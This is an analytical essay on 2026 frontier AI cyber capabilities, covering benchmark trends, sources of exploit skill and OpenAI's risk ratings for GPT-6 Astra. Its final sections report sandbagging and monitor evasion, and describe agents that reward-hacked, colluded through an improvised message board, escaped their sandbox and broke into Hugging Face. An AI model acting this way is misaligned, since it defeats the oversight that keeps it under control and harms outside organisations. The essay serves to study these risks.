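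AISI's measurements are better suited to comparing cyber skill with general skill. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in expert working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend.

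METR, a research non-profit, runs similar tests on software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. AISI's cyber estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so the two rates are practically the same. This favours general coding skill as the explanation. If hidden security training had been the main cause, cyber skill should have grown faster than software skill, unless developers were expanding both kinds of training at a similar pace. Larger token budgets cannot explain AISI's trend, because every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

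General models have also become able to finish whole simulated attacks. The table shows how often they completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Result published | Completed, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 |
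| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

The Opus 5 figure comes from *It was in the system card*, an essay that quotes AISI's findings from Anthropic's own report on the model. The Kimi K3 figure comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

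Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences reliably. If GPT-5.5 and Sol were equally good, a gap as wide as 2 against 7 would still occur about 7% of the time. In May, AISI gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 rather than 2. But Sol also did better on other tests. On AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, Sol scored 95.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Neither model finished Doing Life, a range that adds antivirus software to every computer, but Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in one.

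As of 25 November 2026, AISI's list of posts included no capability evaluation of GPT-6 Astra or any later model. The closest substitute is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete operations. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different developers' scores are comparable, and lists 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. In September, Irregular measured 59% for Astra, well above all three. Astra also solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

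Moving from Sol to Astra also raised ExploitGym scores more than tuning Astra did, so the specialized variants are unlikely to be the main source of offensive skill. But this comparison doesn't show what developers put into the general models.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, which it presents as a general-purpose model, to have security skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by the company's red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, calls these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Logan Graham, who leads the team, gave a similar account in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), describing the model as "extremely autonomous" and its reasoning as sophisticated.

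*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that the model had no training on security tasks at all, which goes further than Anthropic's statement. Coding training in which the model reproduced and repaired thousands of memory errors would be consistent with Anthropic's statement but not with the stronger claim.

Anthropic is also cautious about Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, writing that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". It says "likely" even though it chose the training data, probably because even a developer with the full list of training tasks can't easily trace a skill to particular ones.

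The size of Mythos Preview's improvement at first makes it harder to believe that general training explains it. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a flaw it had found in Firefox into a serious exploit only 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. Anthropic released the two models about two months apart.

A broad improvement in reliability can produce a jump like this. Suppose an exploit requires 20 steps in a row and a model gets each one right with probability *q*. Its chance of completing the exploit is

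*q*<sup>20</sup>

Suppose an exploit takes 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish the exploit about 1% of the time, and one that succeeds 98.4% of the time would finish it about 72% of the time. Even if the model improved steadily at every step, a test that counts only finished exploits would show almost no progress and then a leap. These figures are only an illustration, because real exploits have no fixed number of steps and agents can retry failed ones. The improvement in this example is still large, since the error rate per step falls from 20% to 1.6%.

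A more direct check is to compare Mythos Preview's progress on cyber tasks with its progress in general ability. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Epoch AI's general index, which covers many kinds of task. Its title puts Mythos Preview's progress at more than eight months' worth in two months, while its introduction puts it at half a year's worth, so the model was roughly four to six months ahead of the trend in general ability.

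Those numbers are close, which favours Anthropic's account. But the comparison is loose because the cyber trend covers several companies' leading models, while the other analysis measures Anthropic's progress from its previous model. The interval on the cyber index is also wide enough that security training could have contributed substantially.

The cyber index mostly measures exploitation. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. After its release, reported serious vulnerabilities at 21 major organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just begun Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model and up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

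The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One project is little evidence, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. More computing therefore explains the surge in reported flaws at least as well as a more skilled model does.

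### Longer work and larger budgets

Wang and colleagues recorded how long each model worked on ExploitGym, which helps separate skill from effort. The averages in the table cover all 898 tasks, including those the model failed. A call is one request to the model.

| Model | Tasks solved | Minutes per task | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 102 | 289 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 70 | 375 |
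| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 104 | 444 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 67 | 286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 76 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 14 | 54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 118 | 246 |

GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 in less time and with fewer calls, so longer runs don't explain the difference. Its runs cost more, averaging $34.55 compared with $25.43, which could reflect higher prices or more reasoning in each call. Refusals can't explain the difference either, because GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and would have reached a total of only 90 if it had solved them all.

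Mythos Preview also solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 while making almost the same number of calls per task. Both comparisons suggest that the improvement came from skill rather than persistence, though they can't show whether that skill came from general coding or from security practice.

The Mythos comparison is slightly weaker because Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview an additional file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, state that all models ran with identical prompts. The extra file may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

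Persistence matters more for Claude Opus 4.7, which solved fewer than half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6. The researchers read its trajectories and found that it often classed a flaw as impossible to exploit early in the run. Its runs averaged 14 minutes, while Opus 4.6's successful runs averaged 18, so Opus 4.7 often stopped before the point at which Opus 4.6 succeeded.

Some of those decisions to give up early were correct. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI they believe 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited with protections switched off, which would make about a third of the tasks impossible. A model that gives up on almost every task would still be wrong more often than right.

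Opus 4.7 also did well when Cheng and colleagues had models steal funds, in a simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview managed to exploit one of the contracts. Opus 4.7's low ExploitGym score probably reflects a habit of stopping early rather than a loss of skill. To confirm this, someone would need to rerun Opus 4.7 in a harness that keeps it from stopping, as Kang and colleagues did with Xiaomi's model on ExploitBench.

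Models that have learned to keep going can benefit from a larger token limit. On The Last Ones, AISI found that performance would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens, and that recent models benefit most from larger limits. Since all the models have the same limit, the differences between them come from how well they use it. The test therefore favours models that can work on their own for longer, which involves keeping track of a plan, remembering what earlier steps revealed and recovering from mistakes.

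Persistence has limits, however. OpenAI ran Sol for days at a time on widely used, well-defended software. The model found promising flaws and discarded dead ends, but it did not produce a complete exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judging which flaws deserved deeper work and turning crashes into something an attacker could control, and that a wider search would not have solved this.

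Anthropic's newer models show a similar split between running an operation and building an exploit. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on The Last Ones. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a later release, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a Firefox test. General autonomy may be enough to attack a weakly defended network, while building exploits depends on something the Mythos models have more of, which could be general ability or practice with security tasks.

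### Security tasks in the general mix

All these comparisons assume that the general models were not tuned for security tasks, which may be wrong. Developers seldom disclose how many security tasks they include in general training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists broad data sources, such as public information and user data, but not the kinds of tasks used in training.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's general models had security training. In December 2025, in the same post that reported the rise from 27% to 76%, the company said it was investing in "strengthening our models for defensive cybersecurity tasks". Training on defensive tasks also teaches much of what an attacker needs. OpenAI did not say when this work began, so it is unclear whether it contributed to the rise.

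Even a small share of security tasks can give a model a lot of practice. Xiaomi disclosed that cyber tasks made up 4% of its training mix, which works out at about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts in every training step. One step therefore has about twice as many attempts as the 486 trajectories on which Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned their CTF models, although many of Xiaomi's attempts will have failed or taught the model nothing.

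A model with 4% security tasks in its training mix would ordinarily be called "general", and its developer could truthfully say that it had not optimized the model for cyber work. Comparing a specialized variant with such a model therefore shows only how much the specialized training adds, and can't separate the effect of general training from the effect of the security tasks already in the mix.

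In some cases, a model can't simply have remembered a published solution. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 built a working exploit for a V8 flaw that became known only after the model's training data ended. It could still have practised on many similar flaws. The exploit stopped working when the researchers switched the normal protections back on.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 seems at first to offer better evidence of hidden cyber training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it does well on general tests but poorly on exploitation. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, and never managed to run its own code. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain the low score.

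The Decoder bases its explanation on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of coding and very little exploitation. If this is what happened, exploit skill does not simply come with coding skill, and the leading US models must have acquired it from something that Kimi K3's training lacked.

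An ordinary lag behind closed models explains Kimi K3's result about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Five months earlier, the leading closed models included Opus 4.6, which also could not run its own code on any ExploitBench flaw. Mythos Preview, the first model to do so regularly, appeared only in April. Kimi K3 is therefore about where a model with a normal lag should be, and the accusation against Moonshot remains unproven.

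An early version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range, but a newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI judged the early version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April release much stronger. The two versions presumably share most of their training, so whatever Anthropic did between them had a large effect. AISI did not report whether this was more training on coding, on long tasks in general, or on security.

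A developer could settle the question by training two copies of the same model with the same amount of compute, one on the usual mix of tasks and one with the security tasks replaced by ordinary programming. If both did equally well on ExploitGym with the same token budget, general training would be enough to produce the skill. If the second copy scored well below the first, much of what developers now describe as a by-product of better coding would depend on security practice. Testing each copy with several token budgets would also show whether the security tasks had taught the model new techniques or mainly trained it to keep working for longer.

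## How risk ratings steer training and release

OpenAI rates a model by what it can do, whether the ability came from security training or from general training. The rating determines which precautions the company must take while it develops, uses and sells the model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra before settling on a rating.

### What High and Critical mean

A model reaches one of OpenAI's two levels, High or Critical, if it meets at least one of that level's two conditions. The definition of High comes from a December 2025 OpenAI post, and the definition of Critical comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

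| Level | Building exploits | Carrying out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Develops working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely | Gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites |
| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal |

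A hardened system, such as a browser that confines a web page's code to a sandbox, has extra layers of protection. The High and Critical levels differ mainly in breadth and independence. A model can be rated High if it makes a skilled attacker much faster, but a Critical model doesn't need the attacker's skill. Neither definition contains a number, so OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many".

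A Critical rating requires safeguards even when only OpenAI's own staff use the model. OpenAI can release a Critical model only after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released one to the public after Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. The rating describes the danger before safeguards, so the release decision depends on the risk that remains once they are in place.

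Factors besides risk ratings affect releases. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High, but says it began with a limited preview for a few trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

Other leading developers rate cyber risk differently from OpenAI, whose levels mostly describe technical feats. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level for cyber misuse, defined by consequences. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold. The wording of both policies may have changed since. Anthropic nevertheless gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, so a developer can restrict a model even when no formal threshold requires it.

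### From a warning to a release in four weeks

In early August, internal tests showed that Astra had advanced significantly in cybersecurity and agentic coding. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical risk rating, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI began to act when it could no longer show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it.

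OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt the work. A new version had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely for coding.

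The rating was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. The two-week pause followed from the breach, and the pause in Astra work that failed the new requirements followed from the rating, but the breach and the rating came so close together that outsiders can't tell how much of the overall delay each caused.

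OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. An internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

### The evidence behind the Astra rating

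OpenAI retired the tests it had used to identify High models, its internal CTF challenges and a suite called CVE-Bench, because both were saturated. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the historical flaws in ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned V8 flaw, recalled a different one and used that to run its own code. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The launch announcement by OpenAI and the system card give these results for the new version and three other tests:

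| Test | What the model must do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit recently disclosed V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 45.5% | 4.5% |

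The fall from 100% on the old flaws to 39.0% on the new ones looks like strong evidence that Astra had relied on memory. But the two figures probably count attempts differently. On the original suite, a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts runs the model's own code. The same method on 20 flaws, without partial credit, could only give multiples of 5%, so the 39.0% is probably an average over attempts. If all the flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeds in 39% of attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts

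1 − 0.61<sup>5</sup> ≈ 92%

of the time. Real flaws vary in difficulty, which would lower this figure, but much of the apparent fall could still come from the counting. The comparison between Astra and Sol on the same new flaws is more informative, and there Astra did about seven times as well.

Sandbox Bench comes closer to the definition of Critical because all but one of the flaws it includes were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. Astra succeeded on four of the five language runtimes, which execute programs, but only one of the three proxies, which control network traffic.

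Even these results couldn't settle the rating, because OpenAI doesn't give a score on cyber tests at which a model becomes Critical. The decision therefore rested heavily on what experts saw Astra do. The biology section of the same system card does give indicative thresholds, such as 31% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then watched it attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The model could search the web and divide its work among up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety and check results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. These tests therefore match the definition of Critical much more closely than a suite that gives the model a known flaw.

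In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and built a complete chain of exploits in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Against the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. *Path to Astra* describes this attack as a combination of several flaws, while the system card describes a finished exploit that used one.

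These tests are good evidence that Astra can work independently, although the experts had to notice the missing browser protections. They are weaker evidence for "many" systems because they cover only two. Irregular's tests add some breadth, since Astra found and exploited zero-days in a database system, a browser and a mobile phone, among other targets. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it ran its browser challenge with the content sandbox switched off.

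OpenAI's and Irregular's results can both be right. OpenAI ran up to 64 subagents against one browser for 41 hours, and Irregular is unlikely to have put that much effort into each of 226 challenges. The two may also mean different things by "hardened". A Critical rating would have been hard to justify from Irregular's results alone, but OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings and chose the more cautious rating.

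### How OpenAI rated its tuned variants

Three days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and rated it High. OpenAI says it trained the variant for tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. It reports that the variant improved over Sol on some tasks "that we directly trained for", but not enough to reach Critical. It doesn't say how much more improvement would have made it Critical.

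According to the same announcement, OpenAI had used the variant to find over 400 flaws in a popular operating-system kernel that could lead to privilege escalation, and at least five in a mobile operating system, some of which formed a chain. It also found three critical flaws in a popular database and two in V8 that together broke out of V8's memory sandbox. A Critical rating requires zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, and these findings come close to that.

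The announcement doesn't compare the variant's findings with the definition, so the reason for the lower rating has to be inferred. The most likely reason is that people took part. OpenAI's researchers used the variant to study software they had selected, whereas Astra's testers could not guide the research. Many of the findings were also flaws rather than finished exploits, and an attacker who escapes V8's memory sandbox is still inside the browser's outer sandbox. OpenAI had kept the base model, Sol, below Critical for a similar reason, having found that Sol could discover flaws and build pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete, autonomous attacks on hardened targets.

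If that is right, tuning can make a model much more useful to a professional without changing its rating. A variant that wrote exploits more reliably would score higher on tests, but it would still be rated High if it needed a person to choose targets and help it when it got stuck.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and its base model, Astra, as Critical. Because that is the highest level, the rating can't show how much tuning improved Astra's offensive ability. Test scores suggest a modest gain at most.

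OpenAI nevertheless released the two models on very different terms. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company gave Astra to ordinary subscribers but limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse. Much of the difference comes from how willing each model is to carry out offensive requests. With its normal safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to create demonstration exploits. OpenAI can't rely on the same refusals in a variant it trains to do this work, so it has to control who uses that variant.

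### A suite as target and as gauge

Developers use task suites both to decide what to train a model to do better and to judge when a model has become dangerous enough to need more safeguards.

OpenAI's documents show that it has used some test suites as targets. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days and judge their severity accurately, and it built an internal test for these abilities. It created the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to measure how far refusals had fallen. The diagram in Johnson's report shows ExploitGym being used for scope training.

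These examples show that OpenAI measures progress towards its training goals. Low scores presumably also influence which tasks its staff add to the next training run, since the measurements would otherwise be of little use. But OpenAI doesn't describe how it chooses these tasks, and it hasn't disclosed whether any tasks from the test suites behind a risk rating appear in training.

A suite that serves as a target becomes a worse gauge, even if the model never sees the test tasks. Suppose that attacking real systems involves 100 equally important kinds of task, and that a suite covers ten of them. A developer decides to add safeguards when a model scores 60%. The figures are hypothetical:

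| Model | Suite (10 kinds) | Other tasks (90 kinds) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Trained on the suite's kinds of task | 80% | 33% | 38% |
| Improved by general training | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The original model's score on the suite matches its overall ability. Training on the suite's ten kinds of task raises the score to 80%, above the alarm threshold of 60%, although the model has improved only slightly overall. The developer might reasonably conclude that the threshold was too low and raise it to 85%. The generally improved model, which scores 70%, would then pass without extra safeguards, although it is by far the most dangerous of the three.

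Held-out tasks, which the developer keeps out of training, can expose narrow training only if they are of different kinds from the training tasks. New tasks of the same ten kinds would show whether the narrowly trained model had memorized answers, but it could still score about 80% on them because it has learned those kinds of task. Only tasks from the other 90 kinds would reveal its 33% score. In the cryptography experiment by Muzsai and colleagues, for example, the model trained without hints did well on newly generated tasks but barely improved on other challenges.

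OpenAI deals with both problems in some of its tests. Its new ExploitBench flaws appeared after Astra's training data ended, so Astra can't have memorized them. They are all in V8, though, so a model with a lot of V8 practice would still have an advantage. SRE-Bench avoids memorized answers by using 19 privately developed programs. To test whether users can trick Astra into harmful answers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data. A similar rule for cyber tests would keep whole classes of software or flaw out of training.

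An outside evaluator can help because it chooses tasks the developer didn't use as goals. FrontierCyber covers phones, databases and browsers, so training on one kind of target should raise a model's total score only a little. That may be one reason GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on ExploitGym but not on FrontierCyber. But outside evaluators such as Irregular can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

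ExploitBench is now too saturated to measure further progress, so OpenAI will need harder tests even if it never trains on the suite.

### Costs, customers and the developers' reply

A higher risk rating burdens both the developer and its customers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the model's rating, and it now monitors all external use in which the model works with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The safeguards can slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear related to security. At launch, Astra refused to write demonstration exploits even for defenders.

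These burdens give a developer a reason not to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities. It could report a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model a small budget, using a simple harness or counting refusals as failures. The effect could be large, since a better harness more than doubled a Xiaomi model's score in the ExploitBench experiment by Kang and colleagues.

Although a developer would like its models to have low risk ratings, it would also like them to score high on capability tests, because security customers want the most capable model. On the product page for its security models, OpenAI advertises how much more often Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, than GPT-5.5 did.

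A developer's incentive to advertise a model's skill partly checks its incentive to argue for a lower risk rating. A company that advertises a perfect score on an exploitation test can't easily argue that the same model is weak at exploitation. But scores don't determine OpenAI's ratings, so a developer could advertise a high score and still argue that the model needs too much human help to be rated Critical. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber and announced its High rating in the same post, which described hundreds of serious findings but left the detailed evidence for a later system card.

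OpenAI replies that it tries to measure the most a model can do. It tested Astra's cyber capabilities without production safeguards, tried several prompts and harnesses, and reported the best score across all levels of reasoning effort. It also describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

The cyber results published in *Path to Astra* come from the version available through Daybreak Blue, the access plan without the usual outer screening, but the model itself still declines many kinds of attack. It completes 92% of requests for demonstration exploits but only 3.5% of those in the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

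The biology tests in the system card account for refusals better than the cyber tests do. For some, OpenAI used a version of Astra trained not to refuse. For others, it also counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives the highest score the model could have earned. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90.0%, past the 80% threshold. The system card describes no such adjustment for the cyber tests. That can't have changed Astra's rating, which is already the highest, but it could leave another model rated High when an adjusted score would make it Critical.

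The Astra decision is evidence that the drawbacks of a higher risk rating don't always deter a developer from assigning one. OpenAI publicly raised the rating before it was certain, accepted delays, and kept the higher rating even though an outside evaluator had seen no attack succeed against fully hardened targets. But this is only one decision, and OpenAI made it soon after the Hugging Face breach, when too low a rating would have been especially embarrassing. A stronger test would be how a developer rates a model near the threshold when no recent breach is drawing attention.

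### Models that underperform on purpose

Even thorough testing could give a misleading score if the model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research topic, separate from the abilities it rates, and had the safety lab Apollo Research test for it before releasing GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to. It had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. This weakens one of the main ways to catch sandbagging, because monitors read that reasoning for signs of intent.

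The result shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary text, and Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. This is somewhat reassuring, because building a long exploit is a complex task. But failing on purpose may take much less reasoning. A model could give up early or follow an unpromising lead, and the trajectory would look much like an unintentional failure. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to give up early on ExploitGym, which shows how much doing so can lower a score even without intent to deceive.

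OpenAI also looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it rather than only about the task. In September, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasize that it measures metagaming only when the model writes this reasoning down. The measurement would therefore miss a model that considers the grader without mentioning it.

Sandbagging can't have lowered Astra's cyber rating, since the model reached the highest level. The risk of too low a rating is greater for models that OpenAI rates High, and for Astra in AI self-improvement, where its rating is below High.

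Further training offers a partial check on both refusals and sandbagging, because rewarding success should recover at least some of the ability a model has been withholding. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber from Astra to do more security work. If Astra had been withholding a lot, GPT-6 Cyber should have done much better on FrontierCyber. The two models roughly tied, so Astra was probably not holding back much on that suite. The check would fail if the model had also held back during training, because training can't reward successes that don't occur.

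## When models broke out of bounds to score well

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, including methods the developer never intended. Two incidents in July 2026 suggest that models can learn to go out of bounds as well as gain security skills. OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a cybersecurity test. In a test run by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

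### The Hugging Face breach

In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI traces the events to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to reach the internet through an internal service for installing software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

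OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity three times before the breach:

| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
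| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

On 8 July, agents working on ExploitGym tasks used another zero-day in the package service to reach the internet again, and they set up a new message board. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained private CyberGym files. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several clusters.

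Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. According to The Decoder, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its own systems, and announced it the next day.

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received alerts in June and early July, and the tests continued, so the new rules for responding to alerts may matter as much as the earlier warning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

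Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model for abilities including persistence and working with other agents, and never intended to release it. Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI doesn't describe either model as a cyber-tuned variant.

### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

OpenAI puts much of the blame on reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Its researchers searched old training runs and found that some had rewarded this behavior. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its own machine,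 changed the clock and was also rewarded.

Neither task was about security. The agents used security skills to finish ordinary programming and office work, so this habit can develop in general training, without any tuning on cyber tasks.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Under group relative policy optimization, a task that every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. Now suppose that one of 16 attempts cheats and the checker accepts its answer. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of

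(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87

and each of the 15 honest attempts gets −0.26. If eight honest attempts had also succeeded, the cheating attempt would have got only +0.88, the same as each of them. An impossible task with an imperfect checker therefore gives the model a strong lesson in cheating and nothing else. OpenAI's method may differ from this one, but any method that favours better-than-average attempts will push in the same direction.

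OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the breach. Most of it was mild, such as finding answers on public websites. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed their environment without permission. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

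The research model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI believes that agents first learned from an official collaboration tool that working together was useful, and then began to collaborate through unapproved channels. Training also rewarded some of their attempts to use these channels.

Persistence and task difficulty also contributed in July. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Some of these tasks are probably very hard rather than impossible, but the agents working on them had the same reason to look for another way. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more. Because OpenAI set those budgets,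 this is better evidence than a simple correlation, though agents that run longer also have more time to come across the board.

OpenAI has good evidence that its training rewarded cheating and that cheating became more common. It is plausible but unproven that the rewards caused the increase and that the learned habits then caused the breach. A model that gets better at finding flaws will find more shortcuts even if it is no more inclined to look for them. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by retraining an early version of the research model without the faulty rewards and giving it the same test in a properly sealed environment. The company has published no such experiment, and it stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July.

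### The outside investigation

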